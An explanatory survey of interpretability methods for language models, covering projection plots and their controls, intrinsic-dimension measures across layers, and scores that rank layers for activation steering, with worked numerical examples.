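In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the leading directions contain everything a network needs. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. In the second layer, the attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to find the opening bracket that still needs closing. The team used 1,000 training sequences to find the leading directions of these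 vectors, removed everything outside those directions, and ran the network again.

With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on test sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often gave different answers from the original, which was still almost perfect. With eight directions, the simplified network still failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

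The explanation may be the same as for the hard feature. The leading directions seem to capture broad information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is often enough for familiar sequences. The finer detail needed for new sequences accounts for less of the variance.

Models trained on Java code showed a similar but less uniform gap. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy names from earlier in the code, reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other programming languages. But more deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap. All these models were small, and the team simplified attention vectors rather than the residual stream, so the size of the effect at a layer of a large language model is unknown.

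These results also limit what the test in *From Neurons to Neutrons* can show. A model may perform well with a few components on familiar inputs but still depend on the others for different inputs. Someone choosing a layer may therefore miss directions that matter for one kind of prompt if the axes were fitted to another.

### Which control exposes which problem?

| Problem | Control | Warning sign |
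|---|---|---|
| A labelled projection fits chance differences | Shuffle the labels and fit it again | The shuffled classes separate about as well |
| A nuisance feature forms the groups | Colour the points by last token, answer letter, length and position | The groups match one of these better than the concept |
| The groups don't depend on training | Run the same prompts through a randomly initialised copy | The same groups appear |
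| t-SNE or UMAP gives an unstable layout | Repeat with several random seeds and settings | The groups change or disappear |
| The pattern holds only for one sample or type of prompt | Project held-out inputs onto the same axes, including some from another source | The classes overlap |
| Other features hide the concept | Train a probe on the full activations | The probe succeeds where the plot is blank |

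Neither shuffling the labels nor testing on held-out prompts from the same template can reveal a nuisance feature. If true statements are longer than false ones, shuffling breaks the link with length as well as the link with truth, so the original separation will still look like a separation by truth. Held-out prompts from the same template contain the same difference in length. The researcher has to compare true and false statements of equal length, or balance length across the classes.

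Comparing the plot with one from a randomly initialised copy of the model can rule out some explanations based on wording, but not all. A random network has not learned what Alice's opinion means, so groups based on her opinion might appear only after training. That would show that training matters, but not that the groups represent the model's own judgement.

*All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that t-SNE and UMAP results can differ between runs. Repeating them with different random seeds reveals these differences, but a stable result can still be misleading. For example, t-SNE can exaggerate the gap between two clusters in every run. PCA gives the same axes each time apart from their signs, so repeating it on random subsets of the prompts is more informative than changing the seed.

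Held-out data are easiest to use with PCA or a labelled direction, because both have a formula for placing new points. Standard t-SNE only finds positions for the points in the original run, so adding held-out points means running it again, which can change the whole layout.

Shuffling should also cover the entire search. A researcher who looks at six components in each of 32 layers has 192 chances to find a pattern. With 40 prompts and meaningless labels, the largest gap between class averages would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations if the components were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual gap would be smaller, but it could still exceed what one component would be expected to show. A fair test compares the best layer under the real labels with the best layer under each set of shuffled labels.

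### Is a plot only meant to suggest hypotheses?

Defenders of these methods can reply that critics expect too much of a plot. In their review, De Bodt and colleagues place the methods in the tradition of exploratory data analysis, which the statistician John Tukey championed in the 1970s. Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". On this view, researchers use a plot to form a hypothesis and a separate test to confirm or reject it. De Bodt and colleagues give examples from their own work, including an unexpected cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They also point out that plots can reveal duplicated samples and wrong labels, and that clustering algorithms can distort data even more.

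This deals well with the problem of misleading groups, provided researchers actually run the test. If an irrelevant feature makes layer 14 look promising, the researcher wastes some time on steering or patching and then moves on. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise warns that researchers should check insights from UMAP experimentally. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, finds that researchers often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data.

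The reply is weaker for plots that hide structure. Researchers who use a plot to shortlist layers also reject the others, and later experiments cannot correct a wrong rejection if they cover only the layers and directions chosen using PCA. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about causal experiments, which can confirm that a feature matters but don't show that it is the only one that does. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect.

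Tukey's argument also only partly fits this use of plots. Someone choosing a layer usually has a concept in mind and labels for it, so they already know part of what to look for. A probe can test for that concept more directly and with little compute. The plot is more useful for finding what the researcher did not think to label, such as a split by answer letter or a group of duplicated prompts.

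## Can the shape of the activations pick a layer without labels?

Coloured plots and probes both need a label for every input. Researchers can also choose a layer without labels by computing a number from each layer's activations, such as how many directions they occupy, and picking the layer where that number is unusually high or low. These measures help somewhat in finding layers that serve many tasks well, but they contain no information about any particular concept.

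### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations is the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a point in it with little loss of information. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a cloud of activations with 4,096 numbers each may have an intrinsic dimension far below 4,096.

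A popular estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂. Let μ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume around a point grows as the distance to the power d, so when d is large, a slightly wider search takes in much more space. The second neighbour is then usually only a little farther away than the first. If the density is constant nearby, the chance that μ is greater than some value m is m⁻ᵈ. With d = 1, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away half the time, and with d = 10, about once in a thousand. The best-fitting dimension for n points is

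d = n / Σ ln μᵢ.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.20. Their logarithms add up to 0.423, so the estimate is 5/0.423, or about 12. Ratios of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 3 would give 1.8. Real estimates use thousands of points.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, warn that noise typically makes TwoNN's estimate too high, because TwoNN uses only the closest neighbours. They therefore repeated the estimate on smaller random subsets. Another estimator, Gride, uses pairs of more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

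Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 numbers, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38. But a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a good PCA plot. For example, a crumpled sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two, but PCA cannot flatten it.

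### What a flat plot must leave out

The entropy of the eigenvalues measures how widely the variance spreads over straight directions, which are the ones PCA uses. Divide each PCA eigenvalue by the sum of them all, so that pᵢ is the share of variance along component i. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and exp(S) is an effective number of directions. If 100 components have equal shares, it is 100. If four components have shares of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5%, it is 3.4.

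The effective number limits how much variance a two-dimensional plot can retain. For example, with 1,400 activations and an effective number of 100, if the variance is even across 100 directions, the plot retains 2% of it. The plot can retain at most 51%, when two components are large and the remaining variance is spread thinly over all the others. The explained variance gives the exact figure for the plot, and the entropy gives a rough idea of whether a few more components would capture most of the rest.

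### Proteins and images: choose the low point

Valeriani and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of two families of transformers, ESM-2 and Image GPT. ESM-2 models were trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT models were trained to predict images pixel by pixel. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the whole sequence, so each protein or image became one point.

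In ESM-2, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, depending on the model's size. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output. In Image GPT, it peaked at 25 to 32. In the two larger versions, it then fell to about 22 at 40% of the network's depth before rising to a second, shallower peak.

The team used labels to check which layers held meaningful information. For each input, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, they looked for distant evolutionary relatives and excluded close ones. The share grew as the dimension passed its peak, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For photographs from 300 categories, the share was highest at about 40% depth, where it reached 0.35 in the largest model.

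This suggests a rule that needs no labels: choose the low point after the first peak. In another protein model, searching for distant relatives at a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6%. But the rule does not always identify a single layer. ESM-2's plateau covers more than half the network, and the smallest Image GPT had no second peak to define a low point, although its labels were also clearest at about 40% depth.

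### Language models: choose the peak

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran short passages from three text collections through five language models with 32 layers each, and used Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at each layer. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

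The peak seems to reflect something the models learned about language, because it was much lower when the team shuffled the words and absent in an untrained model. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the mid-layer peak with TwoNN.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. Some detected whether a sentence was grammatical, made sense, or described events in a plausible order. Their accuracy generally peaked, or came close, during the high-dimensional phase and then stayed fairly constant. Classifiers for toxic comments and film-review sentiment followed the same pattern, while probes for sentence length became less accurate. OPT is the most persuasive case because its dimensionality peaked late and its probe accuracy also rose late. If both depended only on depth, OPT would have looked like the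 other models.

### Why do the two rules disagree?

| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Proteins and images | Language |
| Each point | Average over the sequence | Last token |
| Test of content | Labels of nearest neighbours | Trained probes |
| Result | Clearest at the low point after the peak | Readable from the peak onwards |

The type of model cannot fully explain the difference, because Valeriani and colleagues also tested a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the sentiment of sentences. Its profile was more complicated, with three peaks and two low points, but the labels of nearest neighbours agreed most at the first low point, at 30% depth. This was a preliminary test with one model and one dataset. The task does not explain the difference either, because Cheng and colleagues also tested sentiment in language models.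 They suggest that their choice of token and use of probes may be partly responsible.

The difference between probes and neighbours could account for much of it. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, and activations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, including that one. A linear classifier that uses that direction is correct 84% of the time for any d. Belonging to different classes adds 4 to the average squared distance between two points, but random variation in that distance has a standard deviation of √(8d), which is 6.3 when d is 5 and 15.5 when d is 30. So the class difference has much less influence on which points are neighbours when d is high.

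Both results could then be true of the same model. A probe can read the property at the peak, and the property affects distances more once the model has removed other variation. Cheng and colleagues' probes stayed accurate after the peak, so a layer just past it would satisfy both rules. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) offers some support from a different test. In two language models, activations for image captions best predicted people's brain activity immediately after the last high-dimensional phase. The low point is probably also better for t-SNE and UMAP plots, which depend on neighbours.

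Before using either rule, a researcher has to decide what each point represents. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the dimension of all the tokens within one prompt, rather than the last tokens of many prompts. They also found a peak in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised the dimension, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiments shuffling lowered it.

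### Is it really the dimension that rises?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these profiles cannot show the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor. Such maps cannot increase the dimension of a set, so the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, but the estimates do rise in the early layers. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because a finite number of token sequences produces only isolated points.

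They attribute the rise to changes in the distances between neighbours. In the early layers of three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratio towards 1. For example, if a point's neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, its contribution to TwoNN corresponds to a dimension of 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises that dimension to 10.5.

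The proof concerns dimension at infinitely small scales, while the estimators work at the distances between data points. At that scale, a layer can widen a strip that looked one-dimensional until it looks two-dimensional. The estimates can therefore still reflect a real change, and the proof does not undermine the observed link between the profiles and probe accuracy. However, "the model adds ten dimensions here" is a poor description of a peak. Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of the eigenvalues follows a curve very similar to that of the dimension estimates. The entropy is easier to interpret, and it can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theory.

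### How much better are the middle layers?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of such measures with performance across tasks. They tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that read text in one direction; BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They identified the best layer after seeing the scores, so a researcher who has to choose in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

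They also computed seven measures at each layer. In Pythia-410M, all of them were strongly related to task performance. The strongest was DiME, which tests whether two versions of a prompt with different typing errors are easier to match than random pairs. Curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive tokens turns, and InfoNCE, another test of matching altered prompts, also did well. All the measures except InfoNCE, including entropy, were lower in layers that performed better. In BERT, however, the strongest measures were LiDAR, a third matching test, and the entropy across prompts, so a researcher with a new model would not know which measure to trust. The correlations also rest on a few dozen layers at most, and because neighbouring layers are similar, two unrelated curves that both bend in the middle could correlate strongly.

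The entropy of the tokens within a prompt dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out unneeded detail. But their formula does not centre the activations, so a very long first-token vector could also cause a dip. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the other 2,047 vectors, the effective number of directions is at most 1.03, however varied those vectors are.

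### Distribution shift in vision transformers

Skean and colleagues attributed the strong performance of middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Of the five vision models they tested on ImageNet photographs, only the autoregressive one performed best at its middle layers. The other four improved all the way to the last layers.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, point out that the training data for these models included ImageNet. They used 11 other image datasets to train probes at each layer of a vision transformer that was not autoregressive. The further the new images seemed to be from the training data, the worse probes on the deep layers did compared with those on the middle layers. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, probes on the last layers did best. They conclude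 that distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the new data, is the main reason deep layers do worse.

The results show that middle layers can perform best even without autoregressive training. They are weaker evidence that shift is the main cause, because fine-tuning gives the model a new task as well as new images, and the team did not measure the shift directly. In a larger follow-up with a more controlled test, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. Across 15 vision models, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption became more severe.

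The follow-up also covered nine language models and provides a baseline that label-free measures should have to beat. The best depth was always between 50 and 70%, so Odonnat and colleagues tried a fixed depth of 60%. Probing the rescaled vector that enters the MLP at that depth was on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than probing the last layer's residual stream. This was 86% of the improvement available from the best layer and recording point. Probing the residual stream at 60% depth improved accuracy by only about 0.5 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose 60% using the same tasks. Even so, a researcher who wants a generally useful layer can get most of the benefit from a fixed depth, without computing any measure of shape.

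### Why these measures cannot find a chosen concept

A label-free measure gives each layer one score for a given set of inputs, whether the researcher is interested in truth, sentiment or sentence length, although the best layers for these may differ. In the models that Cheng and colleagues probed, information about sentence length declined in the layers where information about grammar was highest. Probes for particular words became much less accurate after the first few layers, especially while the dimension was rising, and then tended to improve after the dimension peaked.

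A concept may also barely change the score. Suppose a layer's effective number of directions is 100, and the next layer adds a yes-or-no feature along a new direction that accounts for 1% of the total variance. If the two classes do not overlap along that direction, a probe could read the feature perfectly. But the effective number would rise only to 101, and a change in an irrelevant feature could easily hide that increase.

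Choosing inputs that vary mainly in the concept would make the score more relevant, but it requires already knowing which inputs have the concept. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) offers both a supervised and a label-free method for choosing intermediate layers. For a researcher studying a particular concept, even a small labelled set provides information that the shape of the activations cannot.

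## Can a separation score replace looking at the plots?

A separation score gives each layer one number for how clearly it distinguishes two classes of inputs, so a researcher can rank all the layers without judging dozens of plots by eye. It uses the full activations, so it can detect the concept even when nuisance features take up both axes of a plot. Unlike the label-free measures, it uses the contrast pairs, so it measures separation for one specific concept. But researchers have proposed several such scores, and different scores can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

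### How far apart are the classes?

The simplest scores compare the gap between the class averages with the spread inside each class. Project every activation onto the mean difference, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of the two classes there, and s₁ and s₀ their standard deviations. The discriminability index, which comes from signal detection theory, is usually

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2).

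A d′ of 3 means that the class averages are three within-class standard deviations apart. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that d′ reliably identified the best layer for steering Gemma-2-9B-IT on five multiple-choice datasets. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranked layers by the same index and had similar success in multiple-choice tests.

LayerNavigator, the method of Sun and colleagues, contains a close relative of d′. Its discriminability term is

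D = vᵀS_b v / vᵀ(S_b + S_w)v,

where v is the mean difference, S_b is the scatter between the class averages and S_w is the scatter within the classes. D is the share of the variance along v that comes from the gap between the averages, so it runs from 0 to 1. For classes of equal size,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4),

so a d′ of 2 gives a D of 0.5, and a d′ of 4 gives 0.8. The two scores always rank layers identically if the researcher computes them from the same activations along the same direction. Both can be low at a layer where a Fisher discriminant would separate the classes well, because they measure separation only along the mean difference.

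Chance differences between the class averages also inflate D when the direction and the score are computed from the same inputs, as they are in LayerNavigator. The effect is larger at layers where the activations vary in more directions, so one layer can score higher than another for that reason alone.

### Do the pairs differ in the same direction?

D is calculated from two groups of activations, without using the pairing between prompts. The two prompts in a pair often share variation. For example, the activations for both prompts about tax law may lie far from those for both prompts about gardening. This shared variation increases the within-class scatter and lowers D, but it cancels when one activation in a pair is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't affect the steering vector.

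LayerNavigator's second term, consistency, uses the pair differences. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, then

C = (1/N) Σ cos(δᵢ, v),

and the layer's total score is D + C. A C of 1 means that every pair differs in exactly the same direction. The two terms count equally, but whichever varies more from layer to layer has more influence on the ranking.

C leaves out length, so a pair that barely differs counts as much as one that differs a lot. The wording of the answers can also lower C. In the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used to test TopoSteer, one prompt in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and "Yes" shows the behaviour in half of the pairs. Suppose the behaviour adds the same vector b to every difference, while the answer words add t to half of the differences and −t to the rest. The answer words cancel in the average, so it points along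 b. But if t is as long as b and at right angles to it, every difference lies 45 degrees from the average, and C is only 0.71 even though the behaviour has the same effect in every pair.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* proposes a similar score, prompt-boundary alignment. It uses the activations at the last prompt token, before the model has begun its answer, and averages the cosine over all pairs of differences:

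A = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), for i < j.

A and C measure nearly the same thing. If N is large and v points along the average of the differences, each first scaled to length 1, then A is close to C².

The paper uses alignment to narrow the choice to the 15 highest-scoring layers, then searches those for the best combination of layer and steering strength. The experiments covered 20 concepts in three models, with 500 differences per concept at each layer. Reaching 95% of the best result found took an average of 8.2 trials, compared with 13.7 when searching all the layers. The final result changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the reduction in trials probably came from having fewer layers to search, so searching 15 layers from the middle of the network would be a useful comparison.

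The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these cases, alignment varied across layers differently at the end of the prompt than during the response. The score used activations from the end of the prompt, but the steering vectors came from the responses. A researcher can compare the two patterns before steering and search more layers if they differ.

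A low average cosine can have two causes. Different wordings of the contrast may give different directions for the same question, which better prompts could fix. Or the wordings may give similar directions for each question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. The paper divides the average cosine within questions by the overall average cosine, A, and calls the result granularity. If the cosine is 0.6 within questions and 0.2 overall, granularity is 3. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower steering scores even after a long search (a correlation of −0.46). For such concepts, the highest-ranked layer may still be a poor place for any single steering vector.

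### Do the class averages have opposite signs?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a yes-or-no rule instead of a ranking. Like Vu and Nguyen, they pick the layer's mean difference that is most similar to those at the other layers. They then project both class averages at every layer onto this single direction, d, and keep the layers where

(μ₁ · d)(μ₀ · d) < 0.

If c is the midpoint between the two projected averages and a is half the gap between them, the averages are c + a and c − a, and their product is c² − a². A layer therefore passes only if half the gap is larger than the midpoint's distance from zero.

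The rule therefore depends on where zero lies, which is unrelated to how well the classes separate. A layer with class averages of 2 and 10 fails even if the spread within each class is only 1, while a layer with averages of −0.1 and 0.1 passes even if the spread is 5. Centring the activations at each layer first would not help, because with classes of equal size, every layer with any gap between the averages would pass.

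In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the projections of harmful and harmless prompts were both close to zero in the early layers. They had opposite signs in the middle layers and were still separated, but less strongly, in the late layers. In Vu and Nguyen's chart for the same model, the gap widened near the end instead, probably because they used a separate direction at each layer.

Dang and Ngo report that their method kept text coherent in all eight models they tested, judging coherence by how predictable the text was. Steering every layer with earlier methods often failed this test, especially in smaller models. But their method also changed how steering rotates the activations, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of layers contributed.

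### How far do the differences spread?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that D and C both leave out the extent of the pair differences. Steering with the mean difference averages these differences, so TopoSteer treats each one as a point and measures how widely the resulting cloud spreads. It has three steps:

1. Rescale each dimension of the layer's activations to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then subtract the activations in each pair.
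2. Connect the differences with a minimum spanning tree, the set of straight links with the smallest total length that joins all the points into one network. For N points it has N − 1 links.
3. Add up the lengths of the links. This total, L, is the layer's score, and the layers with the highest totals receive the steering vectors.

The method's name refers to topology. If we join every pair of points closer than a threshold and slowly raise the threshold, separate groups merge one by one. They merge at thresholds equal to the lengths of the links in the tree.

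Adding the same vector to every point moves the whole cloud without changing its shape, so L does not depend directly on the average difference. To see what it does depend on, write each pair difference as

δᵢ = δ + σξᵢ,

where δ is the average, ξᵢ is the pair's deviation from it, and σ sets the size of all the deviations. Doubling σ doubles every distance between points, so L doubles too. If the activations spread out around their class averages by the same factor, the within-class variance along the steering direction grows with σ², and discriminability becomes

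D = B / (B + σ²W),

where B and W are the between-class and within-class scatter at σ = 1. A wider spread therefore always raises L and lowers D, provided the rescaling in step 1 stays fixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration with 40 pairs, raising σ from 0.6 to 2.4 increased L from 4.8 to 19.2 and reduced D from 0.98 to 0.78.

This proves the two scores can disagree, but not that L is the better guide. A wide cloud seems a bad sign for steering, because the average vector then represents the individual pairs less well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, in which the cloud splits into two groups and the average points into the empty space between them. They suggest checking how much of L comes from the longest link, because a large share indicates a split or an outlier.

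They also test a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. This sits awkwardly with their argument, because the variant discards length just as C does. It also comes close to reversing prompt-boundary alignment. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so if all the points are about equally far apart,

L ≈ (N − 1)√(2 − 2A).

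The tree is longest where the pairs' directions differ most. The reversal is only approximate in practice because the tree uses links between close neighbours, while A averages over all pairs.

### Four pairs at two layers

A made-up example with four contrast pairs and two-dimensional activations shows how much the choice of score can matter. Each pair has a midpoint and a difference, and its two activations are the midpoint plus and minus half the difference. At layer 20, every midpoint is shifted by 3 in the first dimension.

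| Pair | Midpoint | Difference at layer 10 | Difference at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | (4, −1) | (5, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −2) | (4, −2) | (7, 0) |

The average difference is (4, 0) at both layers, so the steering vector is the same. At layer 10 the differences between pairs point in slightly different directions, while at layer 20 they point in the same direction but vary in size. Along the steering vector, the class averages are 4 apart at both layers, but the standard deviation within each class is 1 at layer 10 and 1.5 at layer 20.

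| Score | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4.0 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Discriminability, D | 0.80 | 0.64 | 10 |
| Consistency, C | 0.93 | 1.00 | 20 |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.73 | 1.64 | 10 |
| Alignment, A | 0.83 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Product of projected class averages | −4 | 5 | 10 |
| Tree length, L | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Tree length with unit-length differences | 0.92 | 0 | 10 |

(The rescaling that LayerNavigator and TopoSteer apply first would change some of these numbers but not the choices.)

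TopoSteer's two variants choose different layers, and so do LayerNavigator's two terms. Small changes to the example would also alter the choices. If the midpoints at layer 10 were at ±10 in the first dimension instead of ±1, D there would fall from 0.80 to 0.04 and LayerNavigator would choose layer 20, even though every pair difference would stay the same. Without the shift at layer 20, both layers would pass the opposite-sign rule. These numbers can't determine which layer would steer a real model better, so an experiment is needed to find out.

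### What happened when the scores chose the layers?

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores on six persona tasks, including conscientiousness, self-improvement and alliance building. They used two Llama and three Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each task, they computed the steering vectors and the scores from about 700 pairs and tested the result on another 100 examples. They steered one, two or three layers, always at the same strength, and measured the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. As a baseline, they chose layers at random from the middle third of the network.

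The table gives the results for steering all the chosen layers at once, averaged over one, two and three layers.

| Model | Unsteered | Discriminability only | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standard | TopoSteer, unit-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 59.1% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
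| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Across five models and three settings for the number of layers steered, choosing layers by discriminability alone did worse than choosing them at random in 10 of 15 comparisons, though one of these differences was only 0.01 percentage points. In five comparisons, it did worse than no steering. The random baseline is sensible because it draws from the middle third of the network, which often contains good layers. But for Qwen-3B, the layer ranked first by discriminability was also in the middle third for every task, so the score led to worse layers from the same part of the network.

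This seems to contradict the good results for d′, which ranks layers the same way as D. The models and tasks were different, but how the strength was chosen may matter more. *Sweep Less, Steer More* spent five runs on each layer, presumably to try different strengths, while Nguyen and colleagues used one strength everywhere. A layer with a good direction can look bad if its vector is too weak or too strong.

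LayerNavigator, which adds consistency to discriminability, beat discriminability alone in 11 of the 15 comparisons and random choice in 13. But its average advantage over random choice was only 1.4 points.

#### Did TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator?

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer did better than LayerNavigator in 10 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. These figures are correct for the unit-length variant. The standard variant, which matches the paper's argument about extent, won seven, tied one and lost seven, and its average advantage was less than 0.1 points. Choosing the better variant in each comparison would give 10 wins, no more than the unit-length variant alone.

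The unit-length variant was ahead by 2.7 points on average, but Qwen-3B accounts for 86% of the total gain. Without this model, the average advantage falls to 0.5 points. The comparisons also overlap, because the sets of two and three layers usually include the method's first choice. Ten wins out of 15 are therefore weaker evidence than ten wins in 15 separate experiments would be.

For Qwen-3B, the unit-length variant ranked the final layer first on all six tasks, so always choosing the last layer would have given the same results when steering one layer, without any computation. On conscientiousness with three layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, well below the unsteered 69.4%. The unit-length variant chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and reached 84.9%.

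This gain may also come from a general shift towards one answer. If the researchers added the vector to the final layer's output, no later layer could combine it with the content of the question, so it would push the model towards "Yes" on every question or towards "No" on every question. This can raise the average if the model leans too far towards one answer to begin with, but it would not make the model more conscientious. Open-ended questions would be a better test.

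The results also changed when the team added one layer at a time and recomputed the scores after each step. With two or three layers, the unit-length variant beat LayerNavigator in six of ten comparisons and the standard variant in four.

#### Other scores and actual trials

Nguyen and colleagues also searched many related scores, using seven definitions of distance and up to five layers. For each model and task, they picked the best combination after seeing the results. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases and were 4.0 points better on average. But with so many combinations, some would probably do well by chance, and none was best for every model and task. A researcher who has to choose a score in advance could not expect the same improvement.

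Testing the effect of steering each layer worked better than using the standard TopoSteer score. W2S-Multi runs these tests on 200 labelled prompts per task, then learns which layers to choose for each new prompt. It averaged 81.3% across the five models, compared with 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes to run all six tasks instead of 8.4. TopoSteer's unit-length variant averaged 81.5%, again largely because of Qwen-3B. The tests were quick because they only required reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A score saves much more time when each test requires generating and grading long answers.

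### What can one number hide?

A high score, like visible groups in a plot, may come from a nuisance feature such as sentence length, which can raise D, C and A just as the concept would. Scores can also depend on small changes in wording. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, found that LayerNavigator's top layer could move by up to 17 positions after slight rewordings designed to make steering fail.

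A plot can reveal some of these problems. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the pair differences for Llama-8B, the points split into two equal groups, depending on whether "Yes" or "No" was the answer that showed the behaviour. D was close to zero along the axis between the groups because this split does not separate the two classes. A researcher could not have detected the split from a layer's D, but it is obvious in a plot that colours the differences by answer word.

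## Is the layer where a concept is clearest the layer where the model can be changed?

Steering sometimes works at the layer where a concept is clearest. But a concept is usually readable at many more layers than the ones where steering works, because the residual stream can carry information long after the model has used it. How well steering works at the clearest layer depends on the task, the model and how the researcher makes the steering vector.

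### Readable at most layers, steerable at fewer

Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison of probing and steering at ten depths in each of their three models. At each depth, they measured how well the best direction separated held-out examples and how strongly the mean difference steered the model.

For truthfulness, the steering effect is how much steering changes the gap between the log probabilities of a question's true answer and its most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model reads the start of a customer review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is how much steering changes the log-odds of positive next words, such as "great", over negative ones. The two effects have different units, so they can't be compared. The table shows eight of the ten layers studied in the 32-layer Llama model.

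| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.979 | 0.457 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
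| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

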